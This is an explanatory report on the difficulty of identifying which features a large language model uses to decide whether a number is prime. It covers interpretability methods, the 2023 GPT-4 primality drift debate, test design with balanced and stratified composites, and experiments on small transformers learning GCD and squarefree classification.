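# Why it is hard to say which features a large language model uses to answer a question such as whether a number is prime

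## What it means to ask which features a model used

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. When asked whether 17077 is a prime number, a model will normally answer yes or no. Explaining why it gave that answer is much harder, even for the people who made it. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to do this, and they often ask which features the model used. That question has more than one meaning, and how far anyone can answer it depends on how the model produced its yes or no.

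### The arithmetic

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Any other whole number greater than 1 is composite. The simplest way to test whether a number is prime is trial division, which means dividing it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and stopping at the first one that leaves no remainder.

The search for a factor can stop at the square root. If 17077 were the product of two numbers, at least one would be no larger than its square root, because two larger numbers would have a product above 17077. The square root is about 130.7, so the only primes to check are the 31 from 2 to 127. None of them divides 17077, so it is prime.

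The number 17063, which is fourteen lower, equals 113 × 151, so the first 29 divisions all leave a remainder and the thirtieth does not. The two numbers look much alike, since both are odd, neither ends in 5, and neither has digits that add up to a multiple of 3. Primality is a convenient test case because a researcher knows exactly what a correct calculation involves and can find numbers for which it gives a different answer from a shortcut rule, such as checking the last digit.

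### From the question to a probability

The model receives 17077 as text, not as a quantity. Software first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that the model processes as single units, and a long number may become several tokens. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a study of false answers, traces a wrong answer to "Is 10463 a prime number?" to the chunks 104, 63 and "prime". The model answered no and offered the factors 103 × 101, which make 10403, but 10463 is prime. If 17077 is cut the same way, the model gets 170 followed by 77, so neither the whole number nor its last digit is a separate item in the input.

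Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors output by the layer below. The attention part, Attn, moves information between token positions, and it is the only part that can bring information about 170 and 77 together. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the vector at each position separately. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and the activations are the numbers computed during it.

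At the end of the pass the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With $s$ for a score, the two candidate answers compare as follows:

$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = e^{\,s_{\text{Yes}} - s_{\text{No}}}$$

Any part of the calculation that favoured "Yes" over "No" did so by raising the score for "Yes" relative to the score for "No", so the difference between the two scores is what we need to explain.

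*Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, a short post on strange model behaviour, reports a test of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on remainders. Trial division uses remainders to check whether a number is prime. For the remainder of 1025 divided by 57, the model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. The right answer is 56, which is also the largest possible remainder after division by 57. Both of the model's answers were close to the right one but impossible, which suggests that it did not use long division.

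### Why the weights do not explain the answer

Someone who wants to know why an ordinary program classified 17077 as prime can open the code and find the loop that a programmer wrote to do the dividing. A language model has no such loop. Its weights (also called parameters) are fixed numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes where these weights come from. Developers start with random values, of which there may be billions or even trillions, and have the model predict the next word in a large body of text. After each of trillions of attempts, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

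Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Nobody wrote a primality routine into the weights. If the model has something like one, it emerged because it helped predict text that involved prime numbers. Training could equally have produced memorized lists of primes, a few rough tests, or a mixture that varies across ranges of numbers.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) compares developing a model to growing a plant: developers set the conditions, but the structure that results is hard to predict or explain. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes that developers have no precise idea why a model makes the choices it does. Not everyone accepts so bleak a picture, but it is hard to dispute that knowing a model's weights is not enough to explain its answers. Someone with all the weights and enough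 time could redo the forward pass for 17077 by hand and get exactly the same probability. The result would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions, and they would have to repeat the whole calculation to find out what the model will answer for 17079.

### Two things called a feature

An explanation has to be shorter than that list, and researchers usually try to state it in terms of features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation (the internal thing that carries the information) and its content (what the information is about). Which contents a model has learned to represent is a separate research question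 from what its vehicles look like.

The word "feature" can mean a fact about the number in the question, such as its last digit or its divisibility by 3, which this report calls an input property. These facts hold whether or not a model detects them. The word can also mean a pattern in the model's activations that represents something, which this report calls an internal feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses in which the internal feature is a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or a node in a larger circuit, and treats this variety as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

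Researchers most commonly treat a feature as a direction in the model's activations. The notation in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) connects this direction to the input using a pattern in the input, a vector that encodes the pattern, and a number for how strongly the pattern is present. Suppose a model had a direction $\phi$ for "divisible by 3" in some layer. The product $\phi^\top h(x)$, which measures how far the activations $h(x)$ for a question $x$ point that way, should be large for 17079 and 17082 and small for 17077 and 17078. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict the presence of the concept and the feature to be causally relevant, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does.

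To explain why the model answered "Yes" when asked whether 17077 is prime, a researcher has to identify the property of the number that mattered, find where the activations represent it, and show how that representation changed the score of "Yes" relative to "No". A partial explanation can be wrong. For example, a model might answer "No" to most multiples of 3 that a researcher tries because it memorized many composite numbers in training, without representing divisibility by 3 at all.

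In the opposite failure, the activations contain information that the output does not reflect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six open models on tasks that they could either do directly or hand to a tool, an outside program such as a calculator. A simple classifier used only activations computed before the first word of the response to predict which tasks a model would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model would fail and one that it would not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Yet by default, the same models called tools indiscriminately, and the smallest made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Finding information in a model's activations therefore does not show that the information determined the output.

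### Three ways of producing the answer

How much needs explaining also depends on what the model does between the question and the "Yes". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whether 17077 is prime. In one version they asked for an immediate "[Yes]" or "[No]". The model then chooses between the two words in a single forward pass, so researchers can inspect only the answer and the activations behind it, without any written working.

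In the other version, they told the models to think step by step. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Each token of that text becomes input to later forward passes, so the model can use a square root it has already written down. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 checked whether 17077 was even, found its square root, listed the primes below that root, tested them and correctly concluded that 17077 is prime. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, its accuracy was 59.6% without the instruction to reason and 84.0% with it.

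The chain of thought divides one opaque step into many smaller ones. Asked about 19997, the same model listed the 33 primes from 3 to 139 and then stated in one sentence that none of them divides the number. No division appears in the text. On 4323 it wrote that division by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder", when 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. A reader can catch the mistake, but the text does not show what in the forward pass produced it. Order matters too: GPT-3.5 in March 2023 tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the conclusion that 17077 is prime. That "No" was an immediate answer, whatever came after it. (Whether a chain of thought is a faithful explanation even when it comes first is a separate problem.)

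The remaining possibility is that the model writes a short program or calls a ready-made function, and separate software runs it and returns the result as text. Sun and colleagues included prime numbers among their tasks, from "Is 29 prime?" up to "Is 104729 prime?", and provided a function called is_prime. Numbers of five or six digits, like 17077, belong to their hardest level. Without tools, the six models averaged 69.4% on easy tasks of all kinds and 15.5% on hard ones, so there is good reason to use code. A "Yes" produced this way is mostly easy to explain, because it means a loop found no divisor, and anyone can read the loop. The network still had to write the code and copy out the result, but it need not have used any property of 17077 beyond its digits to do either.

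Someone who asks a commercial assistant in 2026 whether a number is prime will probably get an answer that follows a chain of thought, often with the option of running code. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes its Claude models' thinking as adaptive, meaning that whether and how much a model thinks depends on its own processing of the request. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 almost always think at the default effort level but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. Users of the Claude app can choose the level themselves, according to Anthropic's support pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists a similar range of settings, from Instant to Extra High. An earlier OpenAI help page says that GPT-5.5 Thinking could use every tool in ChatGPT, and those tools have long included one that runs Python.

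Even on a fast setting, a model may reason before it answers. In November 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1 Instant as able to "decide when to think before responding". These documents describe settings, not behaviour on prime numbers, so a person who wants to explain a particular answer should first check the record of the conversation for any reasoning or code that came before it. To study immediate answers, a researcher has to switch thinking and tools off.

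### What would count as an explanation

Suppose a researcher proposes that a model, when it answers at once, gives "No" to any number with a divisor among 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and "Yes" to everything else. This proposal can be tested on numbers nobody has tried yet. If it is right, the model will wrongly answer "Yes" to 17063, which is 113 × 151, while a model using full trial division would answer "No". This number is a better test than a hundred even ones, because almost any proposal would give the same prediction for those. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs.

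Different internal procedures can give the same answers, so predicting a model's answers correctly is not enough to show which features it used. For example, a memorised list of multiples of 3 and a calculation with digit sums agree on every number in the list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, therefore requires a mechanistic explanation to be localized (tied to particular internal variables), compositional (clear about how they combine), testable by interventions, and predictive on new examples. Researchers can intervene because they can change activations during a forward pass as well as record them.

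Barez and colleagues turn this into two scores. Let $M$ be the model's average performance on a set of questions, for instance the lead of the right answer's score over the wrong one's, and let $S$ be the parts that supposedly do the work:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{with } S \text{ overwritten})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{with all but } S \text{ overwritten})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

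"Overwritten" means replaced with reference values, such as activations from another input. If both scores are near 1, the model fails without $S$ and still works with little besides $S$.

Suppose a model is asked whether a number is prime, and the proposal is that it uses certain activations to represent "divisible by 3". We can test this by copying those activations from a run on 17079, which is divisible by 3, into a run on 17077, which is prime. If the proposal is right, the probability of "No" should go up. If it doesn't change, the proposal is wrong about what those activations do, even if it predicted the model's answers well.

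## Find out what the model actually answers

Copying activations between runs is only worth the effort once the researcher knows which behaviour needs explaining. A model that can tell primes from composites needs a different explanation from one that answers "Yes" to almost everything, and asking only about primes can't distinguish them. A much-discussed 2023 study of GPT-4 had this problem, using 17077 as its example.

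### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

OpenAI gives programmers access to dated snapshots of its models, so Chen and colleagues could put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For the first version of their paper, they took 500 questions about whether a number is prime from an existing dataset and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, and its average response shrank from 821.2 characters to 3.8, about the length of "[No]".

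Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes how some journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, while others said it was.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always printed "Yes" would have scored 100%. To test the models on composites, they multiplied pairs of primes to make 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. They left out any with a factor below 30, so that the last digit alone would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 labeled almost all of these numbers prime, and the June version labeled almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

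Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task, and that the update had changed GPT-4's behaviour but there was no evidence that it had reduced its capability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months, and that fine-tuning, cheaper further training that companies repeat regularly, affects which of those capabilities it displays. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that the fine-tuning data after March may have contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have moved the default answer from "yes" to "no". OpenAI declined to comment on the study.

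Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, picked at random from the same range, to their test. On this balanced set, the March version scored 84.0% with step-by-step prompting and 59.6% without it, while the June version scored 51.1% and 51.0%. The revised paper also gives confusion matrices, which count each type of right and wrong answer separately. They show that the June version almost always answered "composite" to the step-by-step prompt. Of its answers, 49.9% correctly labeled a composite and 48.8% mislabeled a prime as composite.

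The 84.0% score on the balanced set is far above the 50% that a constant answer would earn, so it is hard to defend calling the four models "equally bad". A switch in the default between "yes" and "no" also can't fully explain the change. The revised paper includes a task in which the models count the happy numbers in an interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1). With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 83.6% of these right in March and 35.2% in June, when it usually answered that there was exactly one. Without the prompting, the June version did slightly better than the March one, at 32.0% against 27.0%. The simplest description of the change is that the June version largely stopped working through such questions and gave a stock answer, which for primality was "No".

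### What a shortcut rule would score

It remains to explain how the March version could do so well on random composites and so badly on those of Narayanan and Kapoor. If a test has equal numbers of primes and composites, and a model gets a share $r_p$ of the primes right and a share $r_c$ of the composites, its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{r_p + r_c}{2}$$

The June version's confusion matrix implies that it got about 2.4% of the primes right, the same as in the first version of the paper. If the March version's score on primes was also unchanged, at 97.6%, then $r_c = 2 \times 84.0 - 97.6 = 70.4\%$. The March version would then have recognised about seven in ten random composites, although it recognised almost none of the 500 that Narayanan and Kapoor had made.

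Most composites are easy to recognise. From 1,000 to 20,000 there are 2,094 primes and 16,907 composites, and more than half of the composites are even. Only 906 have no prime factor below 30. A random draw of 500 composites would contain about 27 of these, whereas every composite in Narayanan and Kapoor's set was of this kind. The table below shows what various rules would score on each set. The arithmetic is this report's own. The scores for the revised set are expected values, and actual scores would typically differ from them by about a point, depending on which composites were drawn.

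| Answer "prime" if the number ... | Primes right | Random composites right | Score on the revised set | Narayanan and Kapoor's composites right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is any number at all | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| is odd | 100% | 56.2% | 78.1% | 0% |
| ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 100% | 67.4% | 83.7% | 0% |
| ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and is not a multiple of 3 | 100% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 0% |
| has no divisor among 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 | 100% | 89.0% | 94.5% | 0% |
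| has no prime divisor below 30 | 100% | 94.6% | 97.3% | 0% |
| passes full trial division | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last-digit rule in the third row closely fits the March version's answers. It would score 83.7% on the revised set, where the model scored 84.0%, and it would label all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, as the model almost always did. Someone who knew only these two results might conclude that GPT-4 used the last digit.

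That would be premature, because other rules fit too. Suppose the model recognised every even number and three quarters of the odd multiples of 3, and missed all other composites, including the multiples of 5. It would get about 70% of random composites right and none of Narayanan and Kapoor's. In its response about 4323, the March version wrongly claimed a remainder for 11 as well as for 3. That response is compatible both with a last-digit rule, which gives "prime" for 4323, and with an attempt at division that sometimes goes wrong.

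Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in most cases the models wrote as if they were testing for divisors but did not test any, and quoted the response about 19997 that contains no divisions. They accepted that writing out the remainder for every prime would be clear evidence of reasoning, but thought it unclear whether asserting "not a factor" prime by prime should count. The revised paper includes another run on 19997, in which the March version gave a quotient for all 33 odd primes up to 139. Several quotients are wrong after the decimal point (19997 ÷ 23 is 869.43, and the model wrote 869.87), but none of the errors affects the conclusion. The same model sometimes showed the divisions and sometimes skipped them when asked the same question, so a single transcript doesn't reliably show how it usually answers.

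None of the rules below the first row of the table fits the March version's immediate answers. It scored 59.6%, much lower than it would have scored by calling every odd number prime. An explanation of its step-by-step answers would therefore have been wrong about its immediate ones. The score also doesn't show whether the model mostly mistook composites for primes or primes for composites. A model would score 59.6% if it recognised every prime and 19.2% of the composites, or every composite and 19.2% of the primes.

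### Choosing the numbers

The proportion of primes in a test can decide which model looks better. Only 11% of the numbers in the range that Chen and colleagues used are prime. If they had drawn numbers at random from that range, the March version would have scored about 73% and the June version about 89%, based on the rates above. The June version would have looked much better simply by answering "No". Using equal numbers of primes and composites removes this advantage.

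Easy composites can still dominate the results of a balanced test. To prevent this, a researcher can group composites by their smallest prime factor, the first divisor that trial division would find, and take an equal number from each group. The counts here are again this report's own.

| Smallest prime factor | Composites from 1,000 to 20,000 | Expected in a random 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,501 | 281 |
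| 3 | 3,166 | 94 |
| 5 | 1,266 | 37 |
| 7 or 11 | 1,118 | 33 |
| 13 to 29 | 950 | 28 |
| 31 to 139 | 906 | 27 |

With 27 numbers in a group, a measured rate of 50% could easily be off by almost 20 points in either direction, compared with about 10 points for a group of 100. A researcher could reasonably test 100 composites from each row and 600 primes, and should report the accuracy for each row. A last-digit rule would then be easy to recognize, because it gets all the numbers right in the rows for 2 and 5 and none right in the last three rows. In the row for 3, it identifies only the numbers that end in 5 as composite, which is about one in five.

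Each composite in the harder rows should have a matching prime with the same last digit and a similar size. Size matters because composites without small prime factors are larger, and one with no prime factor below 100 must be at least 101², or 10,201. Without matching, a model that answered "No" more often to larger numbers would seem good at finding large factors.

A small range of numbers can make two explanations impossible to separate. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers language models choose, compared primes with odd composites that are not multiples of 5. The only such composites up to 30 are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3, and 13 of the 16 up to 100 are multiples of 3. A model that prefers primes and a model that avoids multiples of 3 would therefore choose almost the same numbers. The study marks the comparison as unresolved and proposes extending the range to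 1,000. That should be enough, because there are 100 composites with no factor of 2, 3 or 5 up to 1,000, compared with only three up to 100 (49, 77 and 91).

The same difficulty affects *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025), which tested five models around New Year 2025 on 25 numbers, from 5 up to one with 54 digits. By this report's count, 19 of the numbers are prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 76%. Also checking the last digit or divisibility by 3 would not raise that score, because the six composites all end in 1 or 7 and none is a multiple of 3. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, did well, while the other four scored lower and close to one another. Without separate scores for primes and composites, it is hard to know whether the lower scores reflect any ability to recognise primes.

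The models' individual errors are more informative. Five of the composites have the form $2^p - 1$, like the famous Mersenne primes, which include $2^{31} - 1$. The smallest of the five is $2^{11} - 1$, which is 2047, or 23 × 89. The models recognised Mersenne primes of any size, but often called these composites prime too. This suggests that the way the number was written, or its resemblance to well-known primes, affected the answer. A researcher interested in division should write all numbers as plain digits.

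A model could answer correctly about a well-known number from memory, without doing any arithmetic. Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, an earlier account of the same test, says that some of the long primes came from Wikipedia's page on prime numbers. Models may by now have memorized the answer for 17077 too, since it has appeared in a famous paper and in articles about it. The number is still useful for explaining the question, but it is a poor test of a model trained after 2023. Newly chosen numbers of seven or eight digits are safer, though answering immediately then requires more computation in a single forward pass.

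### Recording the answers

The researcher also has to decide what counts as the answer. GPT-3.5 scored 7.4% in March 2023 partly because it tended to write "No" before its reasoning, and scoring its last statement would have given a higher figure. Formatting can also distort the score. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets, and compliance dropped from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June because the later version capitalised the word. A script that searched for exactly "[yes]" would have discarded nearly every answer from the June version, right or wrong.

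The researcher should also check whether the model did what the prompt asked. The June version ignored the instruction to think step by step, so its figures of 51.1% with the instruction and 51.0% without it both measure immediate answers. For current models, the record needs to include the exact version, the thinking setting, whether any thinking took place and whether the model ran code. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment later.

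A word-by-word record still throws away information. As Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, notes, a "Yes" looks the same whether the belief behind it is 0.55 or 0.95. For immediate answers, the probabilities of the two words are more useful, and one can split the lead of "Yes" over "No" for a number $n$ into two parts:

$$s_{\text{Yes}}(n) - s_{\text{No}}(n) = b + g(n)$$

Here $b$ is the model's average lead across all the numbers in the test, and $g(n)$ is how far the number $n$ moves it. In these terms, Kapoor suggests that the update to GPT-4 changed $b$ and that $g(n)$ was never large enough to matter. To measure $g(n)$ separately, a researcher can draw many random pairs of one prime and one composite, and count how often the prime has the higher probability of "Yes". If it does in half the pairs, the model isn't distinguishing primes from composites, whatever its default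 answer. A rate of 90% would mean that the model has information about primality, which a strong default could completely hide from anyone who saw only the written answers.

The probability of the final word is less informative when the model writes out its reasoning first. By the time it writes "Yes", its own text usually contains the conclusion, so the probability shows little more than that the answer is consistent with that text. The researcher then has to generate the whole response several times and count the answers. This also works for services that do not reveal probabilities. Some variation between runs is normal. When Chen and colleagues ran each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

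Todasco tried another way to measure confidence. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematical questions correctly, and bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction. Predictions with bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 73.9% of the time, and those with bets of 40,000 or more were right 98.8% of the time. Many of the predictions were easy because the strong models were nearly always right. The models were also betting on other models' answers, so finding out whether a model's bet on its own "Yes" for 17077 is as informative would take a separate experiment.

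Finally, researchers should vary the prompt. The most useful change is to ask "Is 17077 composite?" as well as "Is 17077 prime?". A model that has classified the number will answer "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other, while a model that always answers "No" will contradict itself. Less obvious changes matter too. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Adding irrelevant text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. Two researchers who both report testing immediate answers may therefore get different results because one used a longer prompt.

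### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since 2023, but published scores rarely isolate primality. Todasco put 100 questions to six models. Judging by the percentages, 34 of these were yes-or-no questions about primality, divisibility and perfect squares. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88.2% of the yes-or-no questions right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning 85.3% and DeepSeek R1 91.2%. Two older or smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3 Haiku, got 47.1% and 44.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

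Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all did better on the 66 questions that required a numerical answer, where guessing is nearly useless. DeepSeek R1 got all of those right, so its three mistakes were on yes-or-no questions. Large primes may be the reason. The first round of questions in the betting experiment includes "Is 67273901 a prime number?" and four other primality questions about numbers with seven or eight digits. Trial division on 67273901 could require more than a thousand steps. All seven primality questions in that round concern numbers that end in 1, 3 or 9 and are not multiples of 3, so a model using only the simplest shortcuts would answer "prime" every time. Without separate results for primes and composites, we cannot tell from the scores of 85% to 91% whether the models carried out a long calculation correctly, remembered some answers or guessed well.

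Models have become more reliable at the arithmetic used in trial division. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 updated in June 2026, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that one in May 2025, but the comparison is uncertain because JavaScript had rounded the product in the earlier answer key. A correct answer might not have matched it, and the older models were not retested. Answer keys for large primes could contain the same kind of error unless they are made with software that handles whole numbers exactly.

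Accurate multiplication makes a 2026 model less likely to repeat GPT-4's mistake with 4323, but does not show whether the model would try 113 as a divisor of 17063 when it has to answer at once. To find out, someone has to run the balanced and sorted test on that model, with thinking and code switched off, and see which composites it calls prime.

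## Work out the rule from inputs and outputs alone

Once a researcher knows which composites a model calls prime, the next step is to look for a rule that would produce the same answers. The researcher needs well-chosen numbers and a clear idea of what each candidate rule predicts for them, but doesn't need access to the activations. This approach has worked best on small transformers that researchers trained from scratch on a single arithmetic problem. A transformer is a network of the attention and MLP layers described earlier, and large language models are transformers too. The approach is harder to apply to a chat model asked about 17077, partly because a yes or no provides so little information.

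### Three rules that predict nearly every answer

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 12 and 18 is 6. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of pairs of numbers up to a million. The models read the numbers and wrote the answer digit by digit. A model using decimal digits got 84.7% of random pairs right. But when Charton tested it on pairs with GCDs spread evenly from 1 to 100, it got only 13 of the 100 GCD values right.

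Both results can be true because small GCDs are common. Two random numbers have GCD $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, so a model that always answered 1 would be right 61% of the time. To find out what else the model was doing, Charton sorted its answers by the true GCD. The model gave nearly all pairs with the same GCD the same answer, even when it was wrong. For example, it answered 5 for pairs with GCD 15 and 4 for pairs with GCD 36.

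He summed up this behaviour in three rules. The answer depends only on the true GCD. The model is right when the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base, which for decimal numbers are 2 and 5. For any other GCD, it gives the largest value it can get right that divides the true one. For the decimal model, this amounts to

$$f(k)=\max\{d\in\mathcal D : d \text{ divides } k\},\qquad \mathcal D=\{2^a5^b : 0\le a\le 4,\ 0\le b\le 2\}$$

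where $k$ is the true GCD and $f(k)$ is the answer. Of the 15 numbers in $\mathcal D$, 13 are no larger than 100. Adding up the probabilities of all 15 gives 84.3%, so the rules account for the model's overall score as well as its individual mistakes. They also make predictions about new pairs. The GCD of 17079 and 17082 is 3, so this model should answer 1.

Charton attributes the role of 2 and 5 to the final digits of a decimal number, which show whether 2, 5 and their powers divide it. Checking divisibility by 3 requires combining all the digits. He tested this explanation by writing the same numbers in other bases. In base 30, where the final digits also reveal multiples of 3, the model got 27 GCDs right and scored 94.7% on random pairs. In base 31, which is prime, it recognised only 1 and 31 and scored 61.3%. Increasing the network from fewer than 300,000 parameters to 714 million raised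 accuracy in base 30 only from 93.3% to 93.4%. These results are strong evidence about which input properties the models could detect, and Charton obtained them without examining any activations.

The set $\mathcal D$ also depends on training. In one run in base 1000, it stayed the same for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Then, within five epochs, the share of pairs with GCD 3 that the model recognised rose from 0.2% to 93%. When Charton trained decimal models on many more small numbers, they learned 48 GCDs instead of 13, including 3, 7 and 11. A rule worked out for one model may therefore not hold for a later version of it.

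The rules broke down when he trained models on equal numbers of every GCD. A decimal model scored 81% on random pairs at epoch 266, 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268. It still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for a whole group kept changing. Pairs with GCD 1, 3, 7 or 9 all got the answer 1, then either 11 or 19, then 73. With ordinary training data, the smallest GCD in a group is the best guess because it is the most common. With balanced data, every GCD is equally common, so the smallest is no better a guess than the others in its group.

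In base 1000, the model's answers no longer agreed even within a group. By epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers for the group that contains GCD 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. The model became much harder to describe even as it became much more capable, and by epoch 740 it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right.

Charton could learn more from each answer than someone who asks a model whether a number is prime. If a model answers 5 for a pair of numbers whose GCD is 15, it evidently detected the factor 5 and missed the 3. But a "No" for 4323 doesn't show which divisor the model found, or whether it found one. Asking for the smallest factor would reveal more, but the model might use a different method to answer that question.

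### Taking information away

Lowry-Duda (2025) had to work with yes-or-no answers in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*. He trained small transformers to say whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. 15 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. About 60.79% of whole numbers are squarefree, so a model that always answers "yes" is right that often.

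A network that sees a number in the usual form slowly learns to recognise multiples of 4, 9, 25 and so on, and can get about 96.7% right that way. Lowry-Duda wanted to know whether there was anything else to learn, so he replaced the digits of each number, up to $10^{13}$, with a list of its remainders after division by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The list for 25 begins 1, 1, 0, 4. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these remainders determine the number, but they do not directly show whether 4 divides it. The models still reached 70.64%, and longer training did not improve on this.

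One plausible explanation was that the models reconstructed the number. Lowry-Duda trained five more sets of models to test this and found no support for it. Given the remainders for the first 10 primes, a model could not write out the number. Given the remainders for all 100 primes, models could not determine whether the number was in the lower half of the range, and did badly at finding its remainder after division by 4. When he left out the remainder for 3, they could not predict it from the other 99.

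In the last and most useful of these false starts, Lowry-Duda replaced the first 100 primes with the next 100, from 547 to 1223. The remainders from dividing by these primes determine the number just as well, but the models now did no better than chance at recognising squarefree numbers. The original models must therefore have been using information in the remainders for small primes.

He then kept only the remainders for 2 and 3. A model with just those two scored 70.1%, nearly as much as a model with 100. This left a question that ordinary probability can answer, which is why two remainders should reveal so much about squares. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4 and so cannot be squarefree. Overall, 40.5% of even numbers are squarefree, compared with 81.1% of odd ones. Answering "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even one is therefore right with probability

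$$\tfrac12\,(1-0.405)+\tfrac12\,(0.811)\approx 0.703$$

Knowing a number's remainder when divided by 3 does not raise this score, because the better guess is still "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. Odd multiples of 3 are squarefree 60.8% of the time, and even numbers that are not multiples of 3 are squarefree 45.6% of the time. Lowry-Duda calculated that knowing which of the first 25 primes divide a number would raise the score only to 70.34%.

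The counts in the paper suggest that the model with 100 remainders did not just check whether the number was even. That rule would label about 10,000 of the 20,000 test numbers squarefree, but the model labelled 12,655 squarefree. It was right on 78% of the squarefree numbers, where the rule would get 67%, and on 59% of the others, where the rule would get 76%. A model can depart from the rule this much and lose almost no accuracy, because many even numbers are about as likely to be squarefree as not. Even numbers with no factor of 3, 5 or 7 are squarefree 48.5% of the time.

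Lowry-Duda himself thinks, more broadly, that the models learned how divisibility by each small prime changes the odds, and the counts are compatible with that. But two rules with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about thousands of numbers, so it helps to compare the individual answers as well as the scores.

He also describes a mistake that slowed him down. The mathematicians he discussed the results with tended to think of ways to compute the function from the remainders, but the model was only predicting its value. People can easily make the same mistake with primes, because someone who knows trial division will look for signs of it in a model's answers.

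Experiments of this kind are more informative when the model succeeds. If a small model can predict something, its input must contain information about it. A model that fails may have been too small or had too little data, as Lowry-Duda points out. His failed attempts are therefore evidence against the idea that the models reconstructed the number, but they do not rule it out.

Adding information to the input can also help reveal the rule. In *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several networks to find a number's remainder after division by 3. Given only the digits, BERT, Google's 2018 language model, was right about 33% of the time, which is chance. When the researchers also gave it the sum of the digits, it got every answer right. BERT could evidently use a digit sum but had not learned to calculate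 one.

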